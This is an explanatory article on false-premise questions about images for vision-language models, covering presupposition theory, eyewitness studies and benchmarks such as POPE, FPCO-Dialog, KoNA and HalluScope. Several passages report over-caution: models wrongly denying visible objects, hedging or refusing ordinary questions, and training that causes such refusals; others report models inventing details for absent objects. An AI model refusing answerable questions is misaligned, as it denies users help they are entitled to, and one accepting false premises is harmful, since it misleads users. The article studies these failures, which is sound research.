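# False-premise questions for vision-language models, and the over-cautious answering that training on them can cause

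## What a false-premise question is and why it can mislead a model

A false-premise question about an image assumes something that the image contradicts. Suppose a photograph shows a bus at a stop on an otherwise empty street. "Is there a car in the image?" is an existence question. It asks whether a car is present, and the correct answer is no. "What brand is the car?" is a false-premise question because it assumes there is a car and asks only for its make, so any brand name would be a wrong answer. "What colour is the bus?" has the same form, but it is a true-premise question because the image does contain a bus, so it can be answered by naming a colour.

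Vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text, often correctly say that an object is absent from an image but still answer a question that assumes it is there. *Antidote* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which named the problem for current models, describes a model that confirmed there was no car when asked directly, then invented a brand for it. The person who asks such a question usually already believes the false premise, and a fluent answer confirms it. Training a model to challenge premises is the obvious remedy, but it can also make the model deny the presence of objects that are in the image, such as a bus.

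### Presupposition and accommodation

In philosophy and linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that carry one. For example, "the car" presupposes that there is a car, and "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Presuppositions typically survive when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question, which linguists call projection. "The car is a Toyota", "The car isn't a Toyota" and "Is the car a Toyota?" all take a car for granted. A question can therefore presuppose something false even though it asserts nothing.

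Philosophers disagree about what a false presupposition does to a sentence. Their stock example is "The King of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that the sentence is false, because part of what it claims is that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that it can be neither true nor false. The same dispute applies to yes/no questions about images. If someone asks "Is the car red?" about an image of a street with no car, "no" is a defensible answer under Russell's analysis, but neither "yes" nor "no" fits under Strawson's. A bare "no" is a poor reply under either analysis, because "the car isn't red" still presupposes a car, so the questioner goes on believing there is one.

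In the 1970s Robert Stalnaker moved the discussion from what sentences presuppose to what speakers presuppose. His central notion is the common ground of a conversation, which Kai von Fintel defines as the set of propositions that the participants mutually assume to be taken for granted (quoted in Gawron, 2021, *Notes on Presupposition*). A speaker who asks for the car's brand treats the car's existence as part of that common ground. Often the listener has never heard of the thing and simply adds it. Stalnaker and Lauri Karttunen both discussed this adjustment in 1974, and David Lewis named it accommodation in 1979. For example, if a colleague mentions having met Fred's sister, few listeners would stop to check that Fred has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accommodation works as long as the new information is neither contentious nor otherwise remarkable.

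A cooperative listener would normally accept an unremarkable premise, such as that there is a car on a street. The same goes for any plausible absent object, meaning one that is missing from the image but usually appears in such scenes. Accepting that Fred has a sister is ordinary courtesy, because the listener has no way to check and little reason to. But the model has the photograph, so it makes a factual error if its answer accepts a car that isn't there.

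### Leading questions and human witnesses

People also go along with false premises about things they have seen. In one of the four experiments in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Elizabeth Loftus (1975) showed 150 students a video of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", and asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. The video contained no barn. When asked a week later whether they had seen one, 17.3% of the students whose earlier question had mentioned a barn said yes, compared with 2.7% of the others.

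Loftus then tested whether merely mentioning an object, such as the barn, could explain the result. Another 150 participants watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed absent items ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?"), a second answered direct questions about the same items ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"), and a control group answered only filler questions. A week later, Loftus asked everyone the direct questions. On average, 29.2% of the presupposition group said yes to the absent items, compared with 15.6% of the direct-question group and 8.4% of the controls. The presupposition group's rate was significantly higher than the direct-question group's, but the direct-question group's rate was not significantly higher than the controls'. So the false reports came mainly from presupposing the object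 and much less from mentioning it.

One item in that experiment illustrates the effect of plausibility. A man pushed the carriage in the film, yet 26% of the controls reported a woman pushing it, although nobody had suggested this to them. Among participants who were asked a question that presupposed a woman, 54% reported one. Expectation seems to explain part of the error and the question the rest, though this is only one item of five.

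True premises also influenced what students reported. In an experiment with a real stop sign, 53% of the students whose first question mentioned the sign later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of those whose question left it out. A premise makes people more likely to report what it assumes, whether or not it is correct, which helps when the premise is true.

The parallel with models has limits. More than four in five of the students whose earlier question had mentioned the nonexistent barn still said they had not seen one. Loftus was also testing memory a week after the film, while a model has the image in its input as it answers. A study she cites from the year before is a closer parallel, because the misleading word was in the question the students were answering. They had just watched an accident, and they were more likely to report seeing a broken headlight when asked about "the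 broken headlight" than about "a broken headlight", whether or not the film had shown one. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite Loftus's 1975 work as an inspiration for their tests of current models in *PVFH-Bench*. It is useful for that purpose, but it is not evidence about how a model works.

### How a model answers, and what POPE measures

A vision-language model usually has the three parts described in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, an alignment network converts those numbers into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece, basing each piece on the image, the question and the words so far. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on captioned images, then fine-tune all or part of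 the model on instructions and questions about images. No step in this process forces the model to check the question's premise before it starts to answer. When the model's text contains objects that are inconsistent with the image or absent from it, researchers call this object hallucination.

The objects that models invent are often common ones, or ones that often appear alongside something in the picture. Li and colleagues examined the captions that four models wrote for pictures from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the collection. In pictures with a dining table, between 56% and 66% were among the ten objects that most often accompany one. A false-premise question probably makes such errors more likely, because it puts the word "car" into the input together with a request that, in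 ordinary training data, is nearly always answered with a brand.

Li and colleagues built POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, as a steadier measurement than counting errors in captions. Its questions all use the template "Is there a … in the image?", and half are about objects that are present and half about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen by three schemes of increasing difficulty: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, and from the objects that most often occur alongside those in the picture. Each scheme has 3,000 questions, six for each of 500 images. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, fell from 88.7% accuracy with random objects to 81.4% with frequent ones and 74.4% with co-occurring ones.

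LLaVA, another of the five, answered "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions. POPE's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. LLaVA's scores of 67% to 69% are therefore little or no better than that program's. The even split between present and absent objects exposes such a model, and would equally expose one that always answers "no". The models tested date from 2023, but *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still relies on the test.

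A good POPE score does not show that a model will reject a false premise. POPE questions are about whether an object is present, and "no" is one of the two expected answers. When a model is asked "What brand is the car?" about a picture with no car, it has to point out the absence without being asked about it, instead of naming a brand. Li and colleagues checked whether models' yes/no answers were consistent with their captions. InstructBLIP mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had denied were present, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned five of 1,445. But a caption request does not name an absent object, so this check does not cover questions that presuppose one. When Wang and colleagues used absent objects that resemble something in the picture, average accuracy was 77.78% on existence questions and 43.51% on questions that presupposed the object.

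### Early work on questions that do not fit the image

The problem is older than today's models. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering natural-language questions about images. In *Question Relevance in VQA*, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) pointed out that VQA systems answered every question they were given. The systems chose from a fixed set of answers, so one could reply to "What is the capital of Argentina?" with "fire hydrant". Ray and colleagues separated such non-visual questions from visual questions with a false premise, like "What is the girl wearing?" for an image without a girl, and from visual questions with a true premise.

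The researchers paired images with random questions from an existing dataset and had three crowd workers judge whether each question applied to its image. This gave 10,793 pairs on 1,500 images, 79% of them with false premises. They then tried two ways of detecting the false premises. The first used the answering system's own uncertainty, on the assumption that it would be less sure about questions that did not apply. This scored 59.7% in its simplest form and 64.2% with a trained classifier, where guessing gives 50%. The second had a separate model write a caption for the image and compared the caption with the question, which scored 74.5%. Low confidence was therefore a weak sign of a false premise, since the systems could be confident even when a question did not apply to the image.

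The caption method also made the opposite error. It recognised 76.6% of the false-premise questions but only 72.4% of the true-premise ones, so a system that relied on it would have refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. In Ray and colleagues' study, raters preferred a system that first checked relevance 65.8% of the time and one that always answered 1.6% of the time. They often preferred the checking system even when it refused a legitimate question and the other system answered wrongly. This is weak evidence for tolerating wrongful refusals, because only about 22 of the 120 questions had a true premise, and the answering system got only 54% of those right. A needless refusal would look much worse next to a model that usually answers correctly.

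Random pairing also makes the task too easy, because a question about a fork may be paired with a picture of a baseball player. To find closer mismatches, Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, used a parser to break each question into its premises. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" assumes that there is a man, that there is a racket, and that the man is holding the racket. A question fits an image only if all of its premises are true there. For each question in the source dataset, they looked for the most similar picture in which exactly one premise was false. The fork question, for example, was now paired with a picture of food with chopsticks. Their dataset has 53,911 such cases, and 50,035 of them involve a missing object or scene element rather than a wrong attribute. In a manual check of 1,000 cases, the premise marked as false was actually false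 97.3% of the time.

Mahendru and colleagues left out questions about existence and number. The answer to "How many giraffes are in the image?" may be zero, so the question does not clearly presuppose a giraffe. A question can therefore mention an absent object without having a false premise.

Giving the detectors the extracted premises helped a little. The best one judged whether a question fitted its image with 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the same kind of detector without premises. Accuracy was 76.7% for missing objects but only 56.0% for wrong attributes such as colour, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Another detector, trained to identify which premise was false, was right 61.1% of the time. With this information, a system could reply "There is no bird in the image" instead of naming the bird's colour. Researchers now want similar replies from vision-language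 models, which have to notice the false premise and word the correction themselves.

### The four outcomes

A question's premise is either true or false, and a model either goes along with it or disputes it. That gives four outcomes, here for the photograph of the bus:

| | The model goes along with the premise | The model disputes the premise |
|---|---|---|
| **False premise:** "What brand is the car?" | Accepted: "It is a Toyota." | Corrected: "There is no car in the picture, only a bus." |
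| **True premise:** "What colour is the bus?" | Answered: "It is red." | Wrongly rejected: "There is no bus in the picture." |

The correction rate is the share of false-premise questions on which the model points out or repairs the false premise. The wrongful rejection rate is the share of true-premise questions on which it denies or disputes the premise. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that replied "There is no such thing in the picture" to every question would reach 100% on both. The table also doesn't show whether the model's answers are otherwise correct. For example, a model that calls a red bus blue has correctly accepted the premise that there is a bus, but has misperceived its color.

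A model is over-cautious when it denies, refuses or hedges on ordinary questions that can be answered from the image. Wrongful rejection is the most obvious form. A model that says "There may be a bus, but I cannot be certain of its colour" when the bus fills half the frame is also over-cautious, even though it denies nothing.

AI safety researchers study a similar-sounding problem called over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a kitchen knife and asks how to sharpen it. A model that declines because knives can be weapons has misjudged the harm, though it may have recognized the knife. If it replies that the picture shows no knife, it has misjudged the image. The two errors need different remedies, but a bare "I can't help with that" could mean either, which is a good reason to test for over-caution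 with clearly harmless pictures and questions.

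## Deciding what a good answer to a false-premise question looks like

A high correction rate is only desirable if the questions needed correcting, and some false premises matter more than others. Take the photograph of the bus with no car in it, and a second photograph of a red train at a platform. One user asks about the first, "What brand is the car?" Another asks about the second, "What colour is the bus?" Both premises are false, but the first question is about something that isn't there, while the second gives the wrong name to something that is. A model could reply in at least five ways:

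| Reply | "What brand is the car?" (no car) | "What colour is the bus?" (a red train) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't answer that." | "I can't answer that." |
| Correction alone | "There is no car in the picture." | "That is a train, not a bus." |
| Correction with help | "There is no car in the picture. If you mean the bus, the badge on the front says Volvo." | "That is a train, not a bus, and it is red." |
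| Repair in passing | Not possible, because there is no car to describe | "The train is red." |
| Silent accommodation | "It is a Toyota." | "It is red." |

A refusal with no explanation doesn't correct the user's false belief, and the user can't tell whether the model found no car, couldn't read the badge or declined because of a policy. Declining makes sense when the picture is too dark to show whether a car is there, but the model should still explain that.

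Correcting the false belief may be all the user needs, for instance if they uploaded the wrong photograph. But a correction alone is a poor reply to the question about the train, because the user wanted a colour and the picture shows it.

Correcting the premise and then helping is usually best, but the help depends on a guess about what the user meant. A phrase like "If you mean the bus" makes the guess explicit, so the user can reject it.

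*See, Say, and Segment* (2023) describes a model that gives this kind of reply. The model outlines whatever object the user names. Any outline of an absent object would be wrong, so the model says that the object is missing, then suggests another query or corrects the mistake in the user's wording. Its feedback counted as helpful up to 67% of the time.

*Do What?* (Hsieh, 2025) applies the idea to a model that controls a robot. The system detects that a false premise makes an instruction impossible, corrects the user or asks for clarification, and then looks for a plausible alternative in its surroundings. Detection accuracy improved by 97.56% over the baselines, and successful responses to false-premise instructions improved by 50.78%. The smaller gain in successful responses suggests that detecting a false premise is easier to teach than responding well to it, although relative gains do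 not show how good the final responses were.

### When a wrong description does no harm

Silent accommodation is always a mistake when the car is missing, because the model has to invent the brand. When the user calls the train a bus, "It is red" is still true and tells them what they wanted to know. A simple test is whether the answer would change if the user had chosen the right word. The colour is the same whether the user says "bus" or "train", but any answer to "Which road is the bus driving on?" depends on the vehicle being a bus.

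The best answer also depends on what the user does next. Someone chatting about a holiday photograph loses little by calling a train a bus, but someone writing a caption may publish the mistake, and a blind user cannot check the picture to notice it. The model seldom has information about which kind of user is asking, so it is a sensible precaution to correct the description in passing. Answering "The train is red" instead of "It is red" adds only one word. However, the user may overlook the correction or think the model means a different vehicle.

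Repeating the user's mistake is worse than ignoring it. If a user asks about a bus that isn't in the image, the replies "Yes, the bus is at the platform" and "Yes, at the platform" both accept the false premise, but only the first states that there is a bus.

### How often models correct a wrong description

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, measured how models respond when a user keeps misdescribing something that really is in the picture. The benchmark has 1,080 images, each paired with a ten-question conversation about one person, vehicle, animal or item of food. The first three questions describe it correctly. The other seven all repeat the same false description, with one of three kinds of error:

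- An identity error gives the thing the wrong name, such as "bus" for a train.
- An attribute error changes a visible property, such as the colour of the stripes on an aeroplane.
- A location error changes where the thing is, such as "on the left" for something on the right.

The pictures also vary in complexity, showing a single clear object, several separate objects, or overlapping objects. There are 30 images for each combination of complexity, object category and error type (3 × 4 × 3 × 30 = 1,080). The false descriptions usually differ from the true ones by a single word or short phrase. The model receives the image and the conversation so far, with instructions only to be a helpful assistant and answer from these, and no warning that a description may be wrong.

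Ma and colleagues tested 20 models and used two language models to judge whether each free-form answer corrected the false premise. An answer counted as a correction if it stated that the premise was wrong or clearly used the right description instead. The first three kinds of correction in the table of replies therefore score the same, whether or not the model also answers the question. The main measure, CorrTP@K, is the share of false-premise questions up to turn K in which the model corrected the premise, averaged over the two judges. At turn 10 it covers all 7,560 false-premise questions each model received, so it is the overall correction rate.

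On average, models corrected about 56% of identity errors, 41% of attribute errors and 15% of location errors. The averages hide very large differences between models:

| Model | Identity | Attribute | Location | All false-premise turns | Wrongful corrections on true-premise turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96% | 80% | 31% | 69% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 77% | 23% | 65% | 1.8% |
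| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 66% | 20% | 59% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 37% | 9% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29% | 16% | 6% | 17% | 0.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23% | 8% | 3% | 11% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 9% | 1% | 8% | 0.0% |

Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the correction rate rose with model size, from 17% at 3 billion parameters to 63% at 72 billion. OpenAI's models did not follow this pattern, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 corrected far less often than the older GPT-4.1. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at telling a train from a bus, so their low rates probably owe more to a habit of answering the question as worded. When asked about "the bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform, which is a reasonable description of the train.

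Ma and colleagues call an answer that leaves the false premise uncorrected "cooperation", and they do not count it as an error. Such an answer may be ordinary accommodation, or the model may have failed to notice the mismatch, and their measure cannot distinguish the two. For the same reason, they do not equate cooperation with sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to what the user seems to believe. They also do not treat correction as a refusal to help, since a model can correct the premise and still answer the question. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, pointed out that a "sedan" was a pickup truck and then said which way it was facing.

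This is a fair way to treat wrong names, but it makes a low score hard to interpret. One model could be detecting errors without mentioning them while another misses them, even though both have similar rates, as GPT-5 and InternVL2.5-8B do. The results for crowded pictures suggest that some failures are visual. Models corrected about 50% of attribute errors when the picture showed a single clear object, but only 34% when several objects overlapped. The rate for identity errors did not decline. The results are also of little use for judging answers about the missing car, because every FPCO-Dialog question is about something in the picture.

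Many of the location errors were easy to ignore. When a user asked about the crust of a pizza "on a black tray near an oven", where only the part about the oven was wrong, Qwen3.6-Plus described the crust without mentioning the oven. Ma and colleagues also tested three models on 30 images with two new sets of false descriptions. The models corrected 75% of identity errors, 73% of attribute errors and 59% of location errors. In the main test, no model had corrected more than about 34% of location errors, even on the first false-premise turn. The choice of wording or images therefore seems to explain much of the low location score in the main test, although the models still corrected location errors least often with both new sets. The small gap between identity and attribute errors was not reliable. When the researchers mixed the two sets at random, identity errors were corrected most often,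 followed by attribute and then location errors, in only 73.1% of 1,000 mixtures.

With repetition, ten of the 20 models corrected less often, their rates falling by more than five percentage points between the first false-premise question and the last. GPT-5.4 fell from 37% to 27%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest drop, from 30% to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max barely changed. A drop isn't necessarily a fault, since a person who has already said "that's a train" might reasonably not correct the next "bus". But the model may also have picked up the user's wording from its own earlier answers. The users follow a script and never react to a correction, which makes steady correction look more useful than it might be with a real person.

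On the three opening questions, whose premises were true, models wrongly disputed the description about 1% of the time on average, and no model did so more than 3% of the time. Models that corrected more false premises also tended to make slightly more wrongful corrections. These figures are reassuring about models as their developers released them, but Ma and colleagues did no training, so the figures don't show what happens after training on false premises. Because the true-premise questions always came first, the benchmark also can't show whether a model starts to dispute true descriptions after correcting the user several times.

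### Questions with an answerable part

Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, set a stricter standard. In their benchmark, KoNA, a model that answers the rest of the question but accepts the false premise has failed. KoNA covers five reasons not to comply fully with a request:

- the question has a false premise
- the photograph does not show the detail clearly enough
- no photograph could settle the matter, such as whether two people are saying goodbye
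- the request is for a physical task
- the request is unsafe

Each of the 3,100 images comes with three questions. For example, one image shows a yellow sign with a large cat followed by two small ones. The single question asks whether the sign shows a large cat followed by three small cats. The compound question asks whether "the three small cats" are wearing collars. A compound question has one part that the model can answer and one that it should correct or decline, so the model should say that the small cats have no collars and that there are only two. The third question asks about the collars of "the two small cats" and needs no correction. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the questions and answers, and crowd workers checked the 1,500 sets that Kim and colleagues used for testing.

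KoNA's false premises concern visible details and are deliberately close to the truth. The instructions for writing them call for a single wrong digit or letter, a slightly wrong count, or a small error of colour or shape. These are harder to spot than a missing car. The single question asks directly about the false detail, much as an existence question does, and only the compound question presupposes it.

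Every model did much worse on the compound questions. GPT-5 passed 63% of the single false-premise questions and 14% of the compound ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 78% to 38%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 88% to 40%. The other three models, two small ones and InternVL3-78B, fell from 35–40% to 9–12%. These results are without the special prompting or training that Kim and colleagues also tried.

Poor visual perception cannot explain most of GPT-5's drop. The two questions share an image and a false detail, so on at least 49% of the images (63% minus 14%) GPT-5 must have passed the single question and failed the compound one. A compound answer also fails if the model gets the answerable part wrong, but across KoNA GPT-5 got that part right 91% of the time. This comparison calls for some caution because the right answer to all the single false-premise questions is "no", which favours a model that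 tends to answer "no".

GPT-5 had less trouble with compound questions in the other four categories, where its score fell by at most ten percentage points, and only from 95% to 91% on unsafe requests. The difference may come from how Kim and colleagues built the questions. In those four categories, a compound question asks for two things side by side, such as the type of a device and the text printed on it. In the false-premise category, the error is in the description of the thing the user asks about. GPT-5 seems able to treat two requests differently, but it often passes over an error that is not itself a request. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-3B refused 43% of unsafe requests on their own but handled only 1% of the compound ones correctly.

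If a model says that "the small cats" have no collars without mentioning the number of cats, Kim and colleagues fail it, while Ma and colleagues would record cooperation. The stricter rule seems excessive for a question about collars, because the answer is the same for two cats or three. It makes more sense for other details that KoNA's question-writing instructions mention, such as prices and bus route numbers. A person who has misread the route number may board the wrong bus, even if the model correctly answers their question about the bus's colour.

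### Choosing the target answer before training

Anyone training a model has to settle these choices, because each training question needs an answer for the model to imitate. If the answer to every false-premise question is a refusal, the model learns to reject whole questions. It would then refuse to say whether the small cats are wearing collars, although the picture shows this. It might also refuse when the user counts the cats correctly, because that question differs from the false one by only one word. Kim and colleagues found that models trained only on questions with a problematic part began to refuse or half-answer ordinary ones.

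The target answer should therefore depend on what is wrong with the question. When the object is missing, the model should say so and mention an alternative only if there is an obvious one in the picture. When the object is present but the description is wrong, the model should correct the description and answer the question. Training it to correct even harmless mistakes is defensible, as long as the correction stays short. When the premise is true, the model should simply answer the question.

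The developers also have to decide how explicit a correction must be and apply the same rule when they test the model. Both benchmarks accept an implicit correction. A stricter test that required the words "there is no bus" would fail the answer "The train is red", and training a model to pass that test would push it towards disputing the user's words even when an implicit correction was enough.

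## Writing the test questions

A test of premises needs questions with false premises and questions of the same form with true ones. To write them, researchers choose pictures, list what each one shows, pick an object not on the list, and check that it really is missing from the picture. They then write a question that presupposes the missing object and a matching question about something the picture does show.

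### Choosing pictures and listing what they show

Most test-builders start from photographs that already have labels, often from MSCOCO, the collection behind POPE. The labels usually cover only 80 kinds of object, so a missing label is little evidence that any other kind of object is absent. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, dealt with this by building their benchmark, HalluScope, in two subsets of about 3,000 MSCOCO images each. The candidate objects come from the human labels in one subset and, in the other, from Florence-2, a detection model that recognises a wider range of things. To get varied scenes, they repeatedly added the image whose caption differed most from the captions of the images already chosen.

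The alternative is to generate the pictures, as Wu and colleagues did for the development half of their benchmark, CP-Bench. A language model reads a caption and writes one list of objects that the scene should contain and a second list of other objects that usually appear in such scenes. An image generator then draws the scene, with the second list as a "negative prompt" of things to leave out. The pictures don't always match the lists. When Wu and colleagues made training data the same way, they had to discard about 4,000 of 14,000 cases after checking the pictures.

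### Choosing the absent object

The simplest method is to pick a random object that isn't in the image. This tests whether a model will accept an absurd premise, such as a statue at a baseball game, but it is a poor test of how the model handles the plausible mistakes that users make.

A harder test uses objects that often occur alongside what is visible. Raw counts are a poor guide, because people and chairs turn up in all sorts of scenes. Khayatan and colleagues therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

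PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images contain a baseball bat, 100 contain a baseball cap and 40 contain both. If the two objects appeared independently, we would expect 5 images to contain both. The actual number is eight times that, so their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. If 20 images contain a statue and one of those also contains a bat, that is the number we would expect by chance, so the PMI of statue and bat is log 1, or zero.

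The researchers rank candidates for a picture by adding up each candidate's PMI with every object in the picture, counting negative values as zero. One of their pictures shows a baseball game with a person, a bat, a belt, sunglasses and a chair. The top candidates include a baseball player, a baseball cap and a baseball glove. The cap is the highest-ranked candidate missing from the picture, so it becomes the plausible absent object. The bat becomes the present object because, of the visible objects, it has the highest PMI with the cap. The researchers also pick a statue at random from the remaining absent objects. They then write one existence question about each of the bat, the statue and the cap. The fourth question has a false premise because it asks which logo is on the batter's cap.

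PMI is known to overrate pairs of rare objects. If two objects each appear in only one of 1,000 images, and it is the same image, their PMI is log 1,000, or about 6.9, far above that of the bat and the cap. This may be why a power outlet came tenth in the baseball ranking. The bias does little harm here, because the method takes the first absent candidate, but it could matter for pictures of unusual scenes.

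For PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues chose absent objects that look like visible ones. They asked a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to find something clearly visible in each picture that a person might mistake at a glance for something else, such as a newspaper that looks like a magazine. The object it could be mistaken for had to be absent from the whole picture, and the visible object could not also be an example of it, which ruled out pairs like "wine bottle" and "bottle". For comparison, the researchers also had a model name an ordinary absent object for each picture. Those ordinary objects covered only 36 categories across 258 pictures, while the lookalikes covered 160.

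The questions are hard because the missing object resembles one in the picture, but the resemblance also changes what they test. If a picture shows a newspaper and no magazine, a user who asks whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half may well mean the newspaper, and "the lower half" tells them where it is. That mistake is closer to calling a train a bus than to asking about a missing car. Some pairs are also hard for people to tell apart. The instructions to Qwen3.5-Plus give crow and raven as an example, and many users could not say which of the two a photograph shows.

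A fourth method is to erase an object from a picture, leaving surroundings that still suggest it. *BEAF* (2024) does this with inpainting software, which fills the gap to match the background. For both the original and the edited picture, it asks whether the object is present. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) also compares models' answers on original and edited pictures, though its 118 images are meant only to show that the problem exists.

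Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026, *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*) applied the method to questions that presuppose the removed object. The method matches true-premise and false-premise questions more closely than any other, because the same question, such as "What colour is the dog?", has a true premise for the original picture and a false one for the edited picture. Some of the picture pairs in their study come from a collection that Yildirim, Baday and colleagues (2023, *Inst-Inpaint*) made to develop a tool that removes objects on request.

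Erasing a dog from a picture may leave its shadow or lead behind, and the picture may contain a second dog. *Behind the Magic, MERLIM* (2023) used an object detector to confirm that erased objects were gone. It also found that only about 0.6% of the detections in edited pictures had no counterpart in the originals, so the editing rarely created new objects. But a detector wouldn't report a leftover shadow. Guo and colleagues had a researcher look at each pair in their smaller review sets. In one set, they kept 115 of 150 candidates after removing 30 during preparation and five more because the image or label was ambiguous.

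Asking about an object that often co-occurs with those in the image tests whether the model assumes it is there. Asking about one that resembles something in the image adds the risk that the model misperceives what it sees. Erasing an object from the image and then asking about it gives the best control. A random object is useful as a baseline, because a model that accepts a false premise as unlikely as a statue at a baseball game will accept almost any other.

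### Checking that the object is absent

Khayatan and colleagues check objects in two stages. They first give the object's name to a grounding detector, a model that searches the picture for a matching region and returns a confidence score. If the detector finds no region, they label the object absent. If the score is above 0.6, they label it present. If the score is lower, they give the region and a description of the whole picture to a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and ask whether the object is there.

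The second stage is needed because no single threshold works. In one picture the detector gave "handbag" a score of 0.598, but the object was a shopping bag. In another it gave a real flag only 0.408. Any threshold low enough to accept the flag would also have accepted the wrong "handbag" label. The second stage got both right.

The procedure still has two weak points. An object that the detector misses completely gets no second check, and small or partly hidden objects are the most likely to be missed. Qwen2-VL-7B is also one of the five models the benchmark tests. If it wrongly marks an object as absent during labelling and repeats the mistake in the test, its wrong answer will be scored as correct. It scored highest of the five on existence questions about plausible absent objects, and part of that lead may come from its role in the labelling.

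Labelling errors affect the scores in different ways:

| Error | Existence question | Question that presupposes the object |
|---|---|---|
| The label says absent, but the object is there | A correct "yes" counts as a hallucination | A correct answer counts as accepting a false premise |
| The label says present, but the object is missing | A correct "no" counts as a failure to see the object | A proper correction counts as a wrongful rejection |

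Errors of the first kind favour over-cautious models, which get credit for denying things that are in the picture. Errors of the second kind make careful models look over-cautious.

Wang and colleagues measured both in PVFH-Bench. One annotator inspected the pictures behind a sample of 200 questions and agreed with 41 of the 43 different labels for present objects (95.3%) and 113 of the 114 for absent ones (99.1%). The 1% error rate among absent objects hardly matters when correction rates differ between models by tens of percentage points, but an error rate of nearly 5% among present objects would be serious in a test of wrongful rejection. A perfect model would appear to reject almost 5% of true premises, while Ma and colleagues found an average rate of only about 1% for real models. The 95.3% estimate is also rough, because with only 43 labels the true share of valid ones could plausibly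 be anywhere from about 84% to 99%.

Present objects therefore need at least as much checking as absent ones, preferably by people, because agreement from another model is weaker evidence. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5-Plus confirmed all 258 present objects in PVFH-Bench, but it had chosen those objects itself, and the audit suggests that some were wrong.

### Writing the question

NOPE was the first large set of questions about absent objects. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had a negative answer, such as "none" or "nobody". They tried two ways of getting ChatGPT to write more such questions from image captions. In the first, they gave it a caption, a question word and a negative answer, and asked for a suitable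 question. Only about half of the results were valid. About 12% asked about an object that was in the picture, and 14% named no object, as in "What is not included in this image?"

In the second method, ChatGPT listed objects that the caption did not mention. The researchers put these into question templates written by people, and ChatGPT then rephrased the results. Three annotators checked 150 questions from each method and judged about 92% of those from the second method valid. Lovenia and colleagues used this method to write about 29,500 questions, with objects that were closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the scene. In NOPE, "zero" is also a correct answer, so the dataset can include counting questions, which do not clearly presuppose anything.

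*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) relied more on people. The researchers collected real and generated pictures of odd scenes, such as a dog dressed in newspaper. For each picture, crowd workers wrote one question with no answer in the picture and one about a subtle visible detail. The researchers later sorted the unanswerable questions into those with a false premise and those that lacked context. People also marked statements about the pictures as true or false, and language models wrote more questions from these statements. *HaloQuest* has 7,748 questions, of which 3,002 have false premises. Only 304 of the false-premise questions are for evaluation, and the rest are for training.

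Annotators removed or rewrote HaloQuest questions that they considered too easy. Wu and colleagues likewise hand-picked the challenging candidates for the test half of CP-Bench. Choosing hard questions keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but its scores don't measure how often models make these mistakes with ordinary users.

Language models or templates do most of the writing in more recent sets. For HalluScope, GPT-5-mini receives a caption and the name of an object that isn't in the image. It must write a question that presupposes the object, uses its exact name and isn't a simple yes/no question. It must also avoid openings such as "Where" and "How many" unless necessary. Language models tend to repeat themselves at this task. Wu and colleagues found that theirs kept producing questions about the colour or brand of cars, so they showed it earlier questions about similar scenes and instructed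 it not to write more like them.

PVFH-Bench uses eight fixed templates about position or size, such as "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" Fixed wording makes scores easier to compare, because a difference between them cannot come from one question being more leading than another. But each template offers two answers, both wrong when the object is missing. This probably makes a model more likely to accept the false premise than a question like "What colour is the magazine?" would, so the results may not carry over to open questions.

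Not every false premise is about a missing object. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, built a dataset called JBA that covers thirteen types of premise at three levels:

- **Perception:** whether something exists, its visual attributes, its number, its state, written text and the meaning of symbols
- **Cognition:** spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions and the type of scene
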